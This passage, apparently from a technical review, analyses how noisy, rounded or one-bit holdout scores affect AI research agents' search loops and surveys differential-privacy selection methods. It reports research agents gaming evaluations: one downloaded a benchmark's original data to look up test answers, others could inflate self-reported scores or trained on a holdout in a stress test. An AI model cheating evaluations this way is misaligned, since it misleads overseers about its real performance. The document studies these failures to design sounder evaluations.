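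The results suggest that a check on different evidence can filter proposals without the losses that a wide margin causes. A useless change may get a lucky validation score, but it is unlikely to also repair a failed workflow. However, the rival systems also write their proposals differently, so the low error rate may come as much from better proposals as from the checks. Zhang and colleagues note that they report single trajectories and that broader claims need repeated runs.

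### Lessons from noisy evolutionary optimization

Evolution strategies mutate a solution, score the offspring and keep the better ones. A keep-if-better loop with one candidate per round is the simplest evolution strategy, and Hu and Tang describe research on noisy evolution strategies, which dates back to the 1990s, as related to their model. Such methods can deal with noise by setting a threshold, scoring repeatedly, or accepting ties to cross a plateau. A small calculation shows what each does in the running example.

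Suppose the true effects of proposals average −0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.3, so about 37% of them help. The table gives the expected true gain per 100 proposals, assuming every comparison has a new error and the mix of proposals stays the same.

| Margin | Paired error of 0.28 points | With one point of noise added to each score |
|---|---|---|
| none | +4.5 points | −2.3 points |
| 0.25 points | +4.1 | −1.7 |
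| 0.5 points | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| 1 point | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2.3 points | 0 | +0.1 |

With only the paired error, the best margin is about 0.09 points, which improves on having no margin by only 4%. A half-point margin halves the loop's progress. With one point of added noise, a loop without a margin goes backwards because it accepts bad changes nearly as often as good ones. The best margin is then 2.3 points, which prevents the decline but allows almost no progress.

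Scoring each version repeatedly and averaging the scores does more against that noise. Without a margin, the result rises from −2.3 points to +1.3 with nine scorings per version, and to +2.9 with 25. This works only if the program draws fresh noise each time, and averaging also removes the protection that the noise provided.

If the noise comes from training seeds instead, each extra score takes another training run. Running each proposal nine times gains about 0.15 points per 100 runs, about the same as running each one once and using the 2.3-point margin. Neither is a good use of compute, and the operator needs better proposals or a less noisy training procedure.

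Accepting ties lets a loop cross the plateaus that rounding creates. Suppose each change moves the score by 0.2 points, up 43% of the time and down otherwise, and the program rounds to whole points. With exact scores, climbing one full point takes about 12 proposals. With rounded scores, a loop that rejects ties never gets there. A loop that accepts them moves up and down within the rounding step until it happens to reach the next value, which takes about 54 proposals on average, and it can't fall back below that value. The final version can end up anywhere within its step, including at the bottom.

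Some plateaus come from the proposals and the error together. Hu and Tang describe the stall by how far above the average proposal a measured gain has to be before accepting it makes sense:

required lead = −μ × √(s² + e²) / s²

in standard deviations of the measured gains. Progress becomes negligible roughly when this lead reaches √(2 ln N), where N is the number of proposals, or about 3.0 for 100 of them. Suppose that late in a loop the average proposal costs 0.1 points and the spread has shrunk to 0.1. On 5,000 holdout examples the required lead is 2.97, so only about one proposal in 680 deserves acceptance. On 20,000 examples it falls to 1.7, or one in 23. Running the same loop for 10,000 proposals would raise the limit only from 3.0 to 4.3. Hu and Tang offer this as a rule of thumb and not as a bound on what a loop can reach.

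### When a margin is worth its cost

A margin is rarely worth having at the start of a loop, when many proposals help and the gains are large. It becomes useful when most proposals are harmful and the error is at least as large as the real differences between them. An operator can estimate both by scoring every proposal on a large separate set during a pilot run. In Hu and Tang's tests, a margin calibrated on a different task still prevented losses from greedy selection on small sets, but it did no better than an ordinary significance test.

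Accepted changes can also have costs that the score doesn't show, such as code that someone has to review or a slower model. If each accepted change costs the equivalent of c points, the best margin for a single decision becomes

margin = −μ × e²/s² + c × (1 + e²/s²)

In the running example, a penalty of 0.1 points per change raises the best margin from 0.09 to 0.27 points. The penalty matters more when the comparison is noisier, because a measured gain is then less likely to be real.

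A margin can also protect the holdout, as in the Ladder, but the 6.5-point margin that the Ladder's guarantee requires would stall almost any loop. A loop that needs this protection can instead keep the margin narrow and limit the number of accepted changes, as the one-bit ladder does.

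## What AI research agents lose with one-bit or noisy scores

An AI agent that sees numeric scores can use them to plan as well as to decide which changes to keep. It can retry an idea in another form after a near miss, or suspect luck when a gain is tiny. An agent that gets only a yes-or-no reply can't tell a near miss from a clear failure, or a tiny gain from a large one.

### One bit in place of a score

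Bertran and colleagues measured the loss on eight tasks. Five were classification tasks: predicting income from census records, labelling synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and recognizing images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the other three, the agent trained an image generator, a language model, or a reward model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

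In every run, a Claude Opus model worked on a training script in a keep-if-better loop. The scoring program returned the holdout score in half of the runs and only the one-bit ladder's "improved" or "not improved" in the other half, with three runs of each kind per task. The holdouts had 5,000 to 50,000 examples (5 million tokens for the language model), and the agents could reach them only through the scoring program. The experimenters kept an equally large set of fresh data for use after the runs.

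On fresh data, the agents with one-bit replies matched or slightly exceeded the agents with full scores on all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues show this comparison as curves without a table of differences, so a small loss on one task could be hidden in the spread between runs. For the classification tasks, they list the final one-bit model together with the limit that the one-bit ladder's counting proof puts on its error:

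| Task | Holdout examples | Improvements | Final holdout accuracy | Proven limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 7 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Income | 50,000 | 7 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 4 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

The gap between holdout and fresh accuracy was at most 1.9 points and always within these limits. For CIFAR-10, the 95% interval runs from about 91.4% to 95.9%, which is enough to show that the final model beats an early one, but not that the seventh improvement beats the sixth. Testing the final model once on 5,000 fresh images would give an interval of about 0.7 points either way.

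Exact scores did no visible harm in this experiment. Holdout and fresh results stayed close on all eight tasks, even in runs of up to several hundred iterations. The one-bit reply therefore had almost no overfitting to prevent, and its contribution was the proof.

### Describing a strategy in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues explain both results by arguing that a winning training recipe is usually a short list of familiar choices, so an agent needs little information from the holdout to find it. They tested this idea with a compression experiment on the runs that had full scores. One agent condensed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a new agent tried to reproduce the model from only that prompt and the training data. A prompt that short can carry very little about individual holdout examples, so a reproduced score is unlikely to come from fitting them.

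At both prompt lengths, the new agents came within 5% of the original holdout score, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 improvements. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. The language-model strategy had about 30 non-default choices and still worked when compressed to 16 tokens. At 8 tokens, the prompt left out the batch size and two details of the architecture, and performance collapsed.

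The 5% criterion is loose, because at 94% accuracy it allows a shortfall of 4.7 points. New agents given an empty prompt averaged 91.1% on the film reviews and 79.2% on the income task, and both averages would have passed when measured against the final accuracies in the table. Passing on those two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the strategy fits into the prompt. The gene-expression task is more informative, because agents with an empty prompt reached only 61.8% on it.

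The compression test can detect gross overfitting. In a stress test, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the holdout examples themselves and told them that their only objective was to maximize validation accuracy. On some tasks they also added wrong labels or shrank the holdout, to as few as 200 images. The agents trained on the holdout. At 38 of 102 recorded improvements, the holdout score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. New agents with 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of those 38, and also failed on 6 of the other 64. The test would miss overfitting of one or two points, because both of its thresholds are much larger.

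### Were the gains large enough for one bit?

Bertran and colleagues take the one-bit result to mean that agents often choose between qualitatively different strategies, whose effects are large enough to detect from only "improved" or "not improved".

A rough calculation supports them. An agent builds its first model before receiving any feedback, so that model should be about equally good with full scores or one-bit replies. In the runs with full scores, the first model's fresh accuracy was 57.3% on gene expression, 78.4% on income and 90.5% on film reviews. From these starting points to the final one-bit accuracies, the average gain per later improvement was 2.9, 0.6 and 1.3 points, respectively. Even if successive models disagreed on a fifth of the examples, the standard error of a paired comparison would be 0.32 points on 20,000 examples and 0.20 on 50,000. The average gains were therefore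 between three and nine times the standard error.

In the public logs that Ji and Ding studied, helpful changes brought a mean gain of 3.6% in the first two iterations and 0.3% from the sixth onwards. At 94% accuracy, a 0.3% gain is about 0.28 points, which equals the standard error of a comparison on 5,000 examples when the models disagree on 4% of them. A real gain of that size would be reported as "improved" about 84% of the time, and a useless change 50% of the time. An exact score has the same error, but it lets the agent see that the gain is small and repeat the run with another seed, whereas a one-bit score doesn't distinguish a doubtful gain from a large one.

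The experiment provides little evidence about that late stage. The agents began from simple starter code, and training runs on GPUs lasted 5 to 10 minutes, which is why the ImageNet accuracy is only 66%. Four of the five one-bit runs in the table were still making progress when they reached the cap of seven improvements and ended.

#### A missing control

The runs with full scores produced only four to eight improvements per task, counting the first model, in up to several hundred iterations. Random search produces about as many, with an average of 4.5 in 50 candidates and 6.3 in 300. The agents may therefore have tried one known recipe after another and learned little from each score beyond which model was best. Agents that search this way would lose nothing with one-bit replies. They might lose nothing even with no replies, if the scoring program kept the best model. The experiment did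 not include a group of agents without replies, which would have tested this.

#### Scores that agents can make for themselves

An agent can also replace the missing numbers by holding back part of its training data and scoring its models on that. The printed instructions for the searching agents don't forbid this, but they leave blanks for task-specific text that might. The instructions for the agents that reproduce a strategy do forbid hyperparameter tuning. On the income task, a tenth of the training data would give a private holdout of 15,000 examples, with a sampling error of about 0.3 points. Bertran and colleagues do not report whether agents did this.

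If the agents used training data as a substitute for the holdout, the experiment compared a numeric score from the real holdout with a numeric score from training data plus one bit from the holdout. The proof would still hold, because it allows unlimited use of the training data. But the experimental result would apply only where training data is plentiful and resembles the holdout. The loss from one-bit scores should be larger when the holdout comes from a later year or a different hospital, because the agent has no good substitute for it.

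#### Other agents and other tasks

All the datasets except the gene-expression data are public, and a model trained on text about CIFAR-10 needs little feedback to find a good recipe for it. However, one-bit feedback was also enough on the gene-expression data, which Bertran and colleagues generated themselves.

Only Claude Opus models were tested, and weaker agents may benefit less from a one-bit score. *Seq@K* (2026) gave models five attempts at each problem and compared independent retries with retries after a message that the last attempt had failed. On two coding benchmarks, the message raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 17 to 26 points, because the model could work out why its code had failed. The same message changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. On a benchmark graded against rubrics, it helped six models by only about one point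 on average. Learning that code failed a test differs from learning that a model did not improve, but in both cases the agent has to find the reason on its own.

#### Three runs each

An experiment with three runs per condition can fail to detect a real loss. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran one agent four times on each of six scientific benchmarks. Gains from ordinary engineering were similar from run to run. But on one benchmark, the gain depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in two of the four runs.

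If one-bit replies halved the chance of such a discovery, from 50% to 25% per run, then with three runs of each kind, the one-bit agents would still make the discovery at least as often as the others in 40% of experiments. Agreement across eight tasks makes a large general loss unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about rare insights, where the size of a near miss may matter most.

### Self-reported scores against a fixed, hidden holdout

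When agents score their own work, the scores are noisy, but the noise doesn't protect against overfitting. On MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions, Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that research agents got worse when they searched for longer, which they attributed to overfitting. The share of runs that won a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if each run had submitted the candidate with the best test score instead of the best validation score.

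*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on 30 of the competitions. Eight agents using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, each with its own GPU, worked in parallel for 72 hours on every competition. The system kept a population of candidates and usually chose high-ranking ones for the agents to improve.

In one version of the system, each agent chose its own split of the labelled data and reported its own score, as earlier agents had, so two candidates could be scored on different examples. In the other version, the system split the labels once, with 80% for training, 10% for a holdout that guided the search, and 10% for choosing the final submission. Separate code scored every candidate, and the agents saw the scores but never the holdout labels.

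The measure was the percentile rank that a submission would have reached on the competition's leaderboard, where 100 is the best:

| Search time | Self-reported scores | Fixed, hidden holdout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 | 19.7 |

Each average has a standard error of about four points. The paper's text gives a slightly smaller gain for the hidden holdout, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. The medal rates suggest that the self-reported average covers 101 runs instead of the planned 90, so the two groups may not match exactly. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the result. The agents did better with the hidden holdout even though it left them with 20% less training data.

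#### Evidence against overfitting

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorized their validation data. Their best evidence is a comparison between choosing the final submission by the holdout that guided the search and choosing it by the unused 10%. If the agents had overfitted the search holdout, the first method should have produced worse submissions, but the difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising for 72 hours with both methods.

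This is strong evidence that reusing one fixed holdout did little harm over that period, whereas Hu and Tang found heavy inflation with 16 selection items. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that agents with more compute might still overfit.

#### Noise, bugs and gaming

Their "evaluation noise" covers more than random error. The hidden holdout made several changes together:

- Every candidate faced the same examples, so a lucky split could no longer help one of them.
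- The system's own code computed the scores, so a bug in an agent's scoring code could not affect them.
- Agents could no longer inflate a score by reporting it generously.
- Data that the search had not used decided the final submission.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested only the last change separately, and it had little effect. They could have separated the effects of the other three by having trusted code score each candidate on a new random split, or by letting agents score themselves on a fixed split. They ran neither experiment, so the 15 to 20 points are the combined effect of noise, bugs and gaming.

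In one reported bug, from a competition to predict which of two chatbots people prefer, an agent's code stored the true outcomes as text but told the scoring function to expect numbers. The function then returned a loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. Such a bug does lasting damage because no correctly scored candidate can beat a perfect score. If one candidate in 500 had a bug like this, a search of 500 candidates would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Random error grows much more slowly with the length of a search, since the luckiest of 500 candidates typically scores only about three standard deviations above its true score.

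Two features of the results fit bugs better than noise. The gap was already 16.5 points after three hours, before a long search could have accumulated many lucky scores. After 24 hours, 46.5% of runs with self-reported scores and 57.8% of runs with the hidden holdout had won a medal, but the shares that had won gold were almost the same, at 30.7% and 32.2%. Scoring errors that ruin some runs completely and don't affect others would produce this pattern, though noise could too if some competitions have much less data than others.

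Noise alone can still stall a search. In the runs by Zeng and colleagues, the recorded gains mostly vanished on re-scoring. Each wrong choice became the starting point for the next round, so runs of the same method diverged further each round, and the true quality of their final results had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points.

Hidden labels do not stop every kind of gaming. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their system on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they audited the code, they found problems with five of the 11. On a task about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and looked up the test answers, which gave it a perfect score, compared with a published best of 0.78. Added noise, rounding or a threshold would not have prevented this, because the answers came from outside the scoring program.

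### Measured doses of noise

Kuo and colleagues varied the noise in hyperparameter tuning and found that it turned the best method into the worst. No known 2026 experiment similarly tests research agents by adding controlled amounts of noise or rounding to their scores. The closest is *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026), which scored programs on small random samples, making the scores noisy.

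In Li's keep-if-better loops, a language model rewrites a short program for one of two tasks. In bin packing, the program decides which container each arriving item goes into. In the travelling salesman problem, it picks the next city on a tour. At every step, the loop scores the old and new programs on the same random sample of 1, 4, 16 or 64 problems. The true score is the average over all 200 problems in the pool. Each setting had six runs of 150 steps.

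The table shows two of the settings, both using Claude Haiku 5.5 and an instruction to write "an improved or alternative version". The noise is the standard deviation of the difference between two scores, calculated from Li's calibration. The gain is the change in true score from the starting program, averaged over the last 50 steps.

| Problems per comparison | Bin packing: noise | Bin packing: true gain | Salesman: noise | Salesman: true gain |
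|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 points | +0.70 points | 6.7 points | −6.2 points |
| 4 | 0.28 | +0.82 | 3.3 | −0.8 |
| 16 | 0.14 | +1.03 | 1.6 | +1.2 |
| 64 | 0.06 | +1.11 | 0.7 | +6.8 |

In bin packing, the loop lost a little over a third of its best gain when the noise was half as large as that gain. Across all six bin-packing settings, loops that compared programs on one problem made 63% to 75% of the gain they made with 64 problems. On the traveling salesman problem, loops that used one problem ended with programs much worse than the one they started with.

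How much noisy scores hurt a search depends on how the language model's rewrites change programs without selection. When Li accepted every rewrite, bin-packing programs stayed about as good as the starting program, while travelling-salesman programs fell about 15 points below their starting program. A search with noisy scores accepts many changes almost at random, so its programs drift towards the quality they would reach without selection. The operator can measure that quality before a search by running the agent for a while and accepting every change.

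Independent attempts can work better than a loop when the noise is heavy. On the salesman problem, Li also had the model write 300 variations of the starting program and picked the best by its noisy score. This took as many scorings as a loop. With samples of 16 problems or fewer, it gave programs 1 to 3 points better than the starting program, and the loops did worse. With 64 problems, the loop was ahead. In bin packing with the same instruction, the loop beat independent attempts at every sample size.

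#### Noise as a temperature

Li's theory explains why such a loop levels off. If the loop scores both programs again at every comparison, it keeps accepting some worse ones, and quality settles where those losses balance the gains. In the simplest case, where the scores that unselected rewriting produces follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation s₀,

settled quality ≈ μ₀ + 1.6 × s₀² / (noise in the comparison)

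Doubling the noise therefore halves the loop's lead over unselected rewriting, however long it runs.

Li used a more general version of this formula to predict each level before the search began. The predictions were too high by 0.08 to 0.24 points when the model edited bin-packing programs, and mostly too low when it wrote new ones. In another test, on written instructions for a language model, the loops did better than predicted. The theory predicts the direction of the effect reasonably well, but not yet its size.

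Storing the incumbent's score instead of drawing a new one avoids this ceiling. In Li's simulations, loops with stored scores stayed ahead at every budget, although the stored score grew increasingly inflated. In a small trial with a real language model, these loops were not ahead after 400 scorings, and the inflation was up to three times the gain from using a larger sample.

#### When the agent reads the noise

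In Li's experiment, the language model saw the current program but not the scores, so noise could cause errors only in deciding whether to keep a change. A research agent that reads noisy scores can also draw false conclusions about which ideas work, and the experiment doesn't measure that harm.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs with a language model, to search for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The winning programs improved on the starting program by less in the final test than they had during the search. The researchers traced part of the problem to noise and changed the scoring program to average over several random seeds.

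In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), the agent itself made this repair while improving a system that writes strategies for cooperation games. It noticed that identical configurations had scored 295 on one set of five random seeds and 100 on another. Over three rounds it raised the number of seeds from 5 to 8 and then to 12, until the average was stable. It could do this because it saw both scores and controlled the evaluation. With a one-bit reply, or with stored scores that repeat the same number for the same model, it could not have seen how noisy the evaluation was.

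## Getting more search signal for the same protection

An operator can often recover some of the lost progress without weakening the protection. The first option to try is a search that needs few protected answers, because the other methods only improve the answers the search still needs.

### Searching on other data and confirming on the holdout

The simplest arrangement gives the search exact scores on a separate split and saves the holdout for candidates that the search has finished with. The search can't overfit a holdout whose scores it never receives, so the scores it does receive need no noise, rounding or margin. In *The Everlasting Database*, Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018) recommend this division and design prices to encourage it. Their program keeps two protected samples. It answers each query with a slightly noisy score from one sample, and stops when the scores on the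 two samples differ by more than half the permitted error, a sign that the query has overfitted. The user whose query stops the program too early pays for new data. A user who fixes M queries in advance pays an amount that grows with log M, while an adaptive user may pay about √M.

The spent data then becomes training data, and any operator can do the same by moving spent confirmation examples into the search split. To guarantee with 95% confidence that every answer is within five points of the truth, the database needs about 63,000 examples before the first query.

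Splitting the holdout set also slows the search. Suppose an operator divides 5,000 examples equally between search and confirmation. For two classifiers that disagree on 4% of examples, the error of a comparison during the search rises from 0.28 to 0.40 points. In the earlier keep-if-better loop, whose proposals average −0.1 points with a spread of 0.3, progress per 100 proposals falls from 4.5 points to 2.8. Adding 0.2 points of noise to every score would slow the search equally but give almost no provable protection. With the split, the 2,500 untouched examples limit the error to 2.7 points for one frozen candidate and 3.5 points for ten.

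Taking the search split out of the training data keeps the holdout whole but leaves less data for training the models. In the molecular study by Ning and colleagues, the agents worked on an 80:20 split of the data outside the test set. In the suite with a 20% test set, models therefore trained on 64% of the labelled data. After the search, the researchers retrained each selected configuration on the same portion before checking it once on the test set.

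Two of their selected changes failed that check, as described earlier, but others did better. For each prediction task, the researchers picked the kind of change (features, model code or outside data) with the best validation gain. These choices beat the baseline on the final test by 0.013, 0.011 and 0.042 in the three suites. On the third suite, an ordinary automated tuner with the same number of trials gained only 0.006.

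In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated search from confirmation on a larger scale. Their agents tried to reduce the token use of Pi, a coding-agent harness. The search began with 152 proposed directions and ran on 535 task environments. From a separate benchmark, EdgeBench, the researchers reserved 11 tasks for accepting or rejecting frozen candidates and 40 for the final evaluation. Failed candidates were dropped, and the search received no feedback on why they failed. The four changes that survived cut token use by 49% while keeping 93.7% of Pi's average score.

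Eleven tasks can catch only large failures. A change that broke one task in ten would leave all 11 intact 31% of the time. The headline averages also cover all 51 tasks, including the 11 used for acceptance. The version presented as the best performer, scoring 5.3% above Pi, is whichever single change scored highest on EdgeBench. Choosing it this way brings the winner's curse back into the final evaluation, and the highest-scoring change was different for each of the two language models tested.

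Confirmation also becomes less reliable when the operator resumes the search after a rejection, because each rejection gives the search one bit about the holdout. By the counting formula, twenty pass-or-fail answers on 2,500 examples raise the limit on error from 2.7 to 5.9 points. That may be acceptable, but the operator has to count the answers. A separate split can't help at all if its examples come from a different source than the data the model will be used on.

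### Releasing only the winner

Where no spare data exists, the scoring program can score many candidates on the holdout and reveal only the best one. This is *private selection*. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, gave a version that works for any scoring procedure, provided each scoring is ε-differentially private by itself:

1. The program picks a candidate at random, produces a noisy score for it and adds both to a hidden list.
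2. It then stops with a small probability γ, which the operator sets in advance.
3. If it doesn't stop, it returns to step 1. If it does, it releases the best entry on the list and nothing else.

The whole procedure is 3ε-private, whether it runs ten times or ten thousand. The proof rests on one formula. Let p be the chance that a single run produces a particular entry, p₀ the chance that it produces a better one, and p₁ the chance that it produces one at least as good. The chance that the program releases this entry is then

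γp / [ (p₀(1 − γ) + γ) · (p₁(1 − γ) + γ) ]

Replacing one holdout example changes p, p₀ and p₁ by a factor of at most e^ε each, so the whole expression changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε). The length of the search affects the expression only through γ, which does not depend on the data.

The program has to stop at random. If it always made exactly K runs, releasing a mediocre winner would show that all K runs had failed to beat it, and the privacy loss could reach Kε. With a random stop, a mediocre winner might only mean that the search was short. With γ = 0.01 the program makes 100 runs on average and misses the best tenth of possible outcomes at most 10% of the time. An operator who knows in advance what score is good enough can instead release the first candidate to reach it, with a privacy loss of about 2ε.

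#### What the random length costs

Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, replaced the coin flip with other ways of drawing the number of runs. They measure the result by the expected quantile of the winner, which is 50% for a single random run. Their formulas give these values for searches that average ten runs:

| How the program sets the number of runs | Total cost | Expected quantile of the winner |
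|---|---|---|
| Always ten | up to 10ε | 91% |
| Poisson distribution | no fixed multiple of ε | 90% |
| Geometric distribution (Liu and Talwar's coin) | 3ε | 83% |
| Logarithmic distribution | 2ε | 75% |

The logarithmic distribution has the lowest privacy loss, but 27% of its searches stop after one run. The geometric distribution needs an average of 28 runs to match ten fixed runs, and the logarithmic one needs about 5,400. Papernot and Steinke tuned the learning rate of a small image classifier in 500 trials, and the Poisson version gave the best accuracy for its privacy loss. Its guarantee uses a looser form of differential privacy, and its privacy loss grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of runs.

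The methods above are necessary when training uses the protected data. When only the scoring does, as with an ordinary holdout, a simpler rule works. Liu and Talwar point out that with Laplace noise, the program can safely take the highest of a fixed number of noisy scores. If it releases only the name of the top-scoring candidate, the privacy loss is 2ε however many candidates it scores.

A rough estimate of the saving assumes 100 candidates with a spread of one point, 5,000 holdout examples and a total ε of 0.1, which caps average overfitting at about ten points.

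| What the search receives | Added noise per score | True gain over an average candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, exact | none | 2.46 points |
| Only the winner | 0.57 points | 2.15 points |
| All scores, with noise | 14.9 points | 0.17 points |

The last row uses the sharper composition rule with a failure chance of one in a million. Releasing only the winner keeps 87% of the gain, and releasing every score keeps 7%.

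This protection matters when each winner shapes the next batch. A single random search barely needs it, since its candidates don't depend on the scores. Suppose a search runs ten rounds of 100 candidates and the program returns only the winner of each round. There are then 100^10 possible transcripts, and the counting formula limits the error to 7.1 points on 5,000 examples, even if the program ranks the candidates by exact scores. Releasing all 1,000 scores rounded to whole points gave a limit of 68 points. An agent that can propose candidates in batches should therefore do so, although it learns nothing about the losers.

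#### Paying only for the candidate that wins

The methods so far use the same ε for every scoring. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) lets the program score candidates at different precisions, with a privacy loss of about twice the winner's ε. If a roughly scored candidate wins, the losers' precise scores don't add to that loss.

The program draws a hidden random number k at the start. It skips each scoring of candidate i with probability 1 − e^(−kεᵢ), so a larger k makes it skip more scorings, especially the precise ones, which have larger εᵢ. It releases the best result among the scorings it didn't skip. Replacing one holdout example can change the odds of a given winner, but shifting k by one compensates for most of the change. The total privacy loss is 2εᵢ + ε′, where ε′ controls how widely k varies.

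Because the program skips some scorings, it has to schedule repeated scorings of each candidate. Suppose a good candidate reaches the desired score half the time and the operator accepts a 5% chance of failure. If ε′ equals εᵢ, the program has to schedule about 300 scorings of that candidate and skips about half of them. Halving ε′ lowers the total ε from 3εᵢ to 2.5εᵢ but raises the number of scheduled scorings to about 12,000. That many is practical if each scoring only draws new noise for a stored accuracy, but not if each one requires a training run.

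A keep-if-better loop that tests one candidate per round has no batch to choose from. For such loops, Ghazi and colleagues analyze a threshold test, similar to the one in Thresholdout, that adds noise once to a hidden threshold and separately to each candidate's score. All the rejections before the first acceptance together use ε′ of the privacy budget, and the acceptance itself uses 2εᵢ + ε′. Unlike the one-bit ladder, the program can also report how far the winner cleared the noisy threshold without using any more of the budget.

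#### What adaptive search loses

Papernot and Steinke's proof covers only candidates drawn at random. A search that moves towards good settings within a batch reveals something with every move. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DP-HyPO*, allow such movement within limits. Their search may sample any setting at most C times and at least c times as often as a uniform search would. Under the geometric distribution, the total cost becomes

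3 × (ε + ln(C/c))

With ε = 0.05 per run, a uniform search has a total ε of 0.15. Letting the search favor one region over another by 5% doubles the total to 0.30, and a tenfold preference raises it to 7, which gives no useful protection against overfitting. For protecting personal data with ε = 1 per run, the same tenfold preference raises the total from 3 to about 10, a more bearable increase. Wang and colleagues found that their method with a Gaussian process beat uniform sampling in several practical tests.

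Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, tune on a random subset of the sensitive data and extrapolate the best settings to the full set. This reduces the privacy loss, because each example has only a small chance of being in the subset, and it shortens each run. They report a consistently better balance of privacy and accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's method. The approach depends on the settings scaling predictably with the amount of data, which is more plausible for a learning rate than for agent-written code.

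### Returning the paired difference

A search that has to compare each candidate with an incumbent usually gets two noisy scores and subtracts them. The scoring program can do the subtraction itself on the exact scores and add noise once. The variance of the answer falls from q/n + 2τ² to q/n + τ², where q is the share of examples on which the two candidates disagree. The effective holdout size rises from n / (1 + 2nτ²/q) to

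m = n / (1 + nτ²/q)

For 5,000 examples and 4% disagreement:

| Added noise (standard deviation) | Effective examples, two noisy scores | Effective examples, one noisy difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 4,000 | 4,444 |
| 0.25 points | 1,951 | 2,807 |
| 0.5 points | 690 | 1,212 |
| 1 point | 192 | 370 |

The gain is small when the noise is small and approaches a factor of two when the noise is large. In the example loop, a quarter-point of noise reduces progress from 4.5 points per 100 proposals to 2.2 when added to both scores, and to 3.1 when added only to their difference. With one point of noise, the loop goes backwards either way, losing 2.3 points with noise on both scores and 1.3 with noise on the difference.

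A paired difference also stops a lucky stored score from blocking later improvements. Noise can still get a useless candidate accepted, but the next comparison uses that candidate's exact holdout score, so the noise does not carry over, although any luck the candidate had with the particular holdout examples does.

The table holds the noise fixed, which is how most operators would set it. A stricter comparison holds the proven protection equal. Replacing one example can change an accuracy by 1/n, but it can change the difference between two accuracies by 2/n, if the old example favored the incumbent and the new one favors the candidate. The difference therefore needs more noise for the same guarantee. With Laplace noise and the simple composition rule, its noise variance is still half that of a difference computed from two fresh scores, but with normal noise and exact accounting this advantage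 disappears.

Two other mistakes can spoil the method. The first is scaling the noise to the standard error of each comparison, on the reasoning that similar candidates need less. A search could then submit near-copies of the incumbent and recover labels almost exactly, the weakness that Zheng exploited in the parameter-free Ladder. The noise should stay the same however similar the candidates are. The second mistake is measuring differences against a changing incumbent, because the noise accumulates. After nine accepted changes, the sum of nine differences carries three times the noise of one, so a Bayesian optimizer needs differences from one fixed reference. As the candidates move away from that reference, they disagree with it more often, and the benefit of pairing shrinks.

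### Precision when it matters

With normal noise of standard deviation τ, each answer uses up protection in proportion to 1/τ², so halving the noise uses four times as much. This suggests giving noisier answers while gains are large and more precise ones at the end. For example, 100 answers with half a point of noise use as much protection as 80 answers with one point followed by 20 with a quarter-point.

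Adding more noise to early comparisons and less to later ones, for the same total protection, helps little and can hurt. Suppose a loop starts 10 points below the best possible score, its proposals are neutral on average, and their spread is a tenth of the remaining shortfall. By a rough calculation, 100 paired differences with half a point of noise each leave the loop 1.45 points short. Using one point of noise for the first 50 and 0.38 for the last 50 gives the same total protection but leaves it 1.55 points short, because the early noise slows the loop when each proposal can gain the most. For a loop that starts 50 points short, the schedule reduces the final shortfall only from 2.45 points to 2.39. A schedule fixed in advance is worth trying only when the first gains are much larger than the noise.

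Rounding more coarsely early in the search also adds little protection, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the rounding step. Rounding 100 scores to a tenth of a point gives a limit of about 26 points on 5,000 examples. Rounding the first 80 to whole points lowers it only to 23 points. The acceptance margin should not follow such a schedule. In Hu and Tang's loops, the right margin was negative for the first rewrite and positive later, because later proposals were mostly harmful.

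It works better to let the search request more precision when it needs it. Ghazi and colleagues describe earlier work from 2019 that releases a very noisy answer first and reduces the noise only if the search asks, so that only the least noisy answer counts toward the loss of protection. With normally distributed noise, the program can draw the small final error at the start and add a larger extra error on top. The first answer includes both errors, and a later answer leaves out the extra one. The first answer then reveals nothing beyond what the later one does, so it adds no further loss. If the program drew new noise at each refinement, the losses would add up, and a sequence that doubles the loss each time can end up losing four times as much protection as a single answer at the right precision.

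Suppose half of 100 candidates are so bad that an answer with one point of noise is enough to reject them. If the program gives only that coarse answer for those 50, it can answer the other 50 with 0.18 points of noise instead of 0.25 for the same protection. This saves nothing late in a search, when all the candidates are close and need precise answers.

### Noise before rounding

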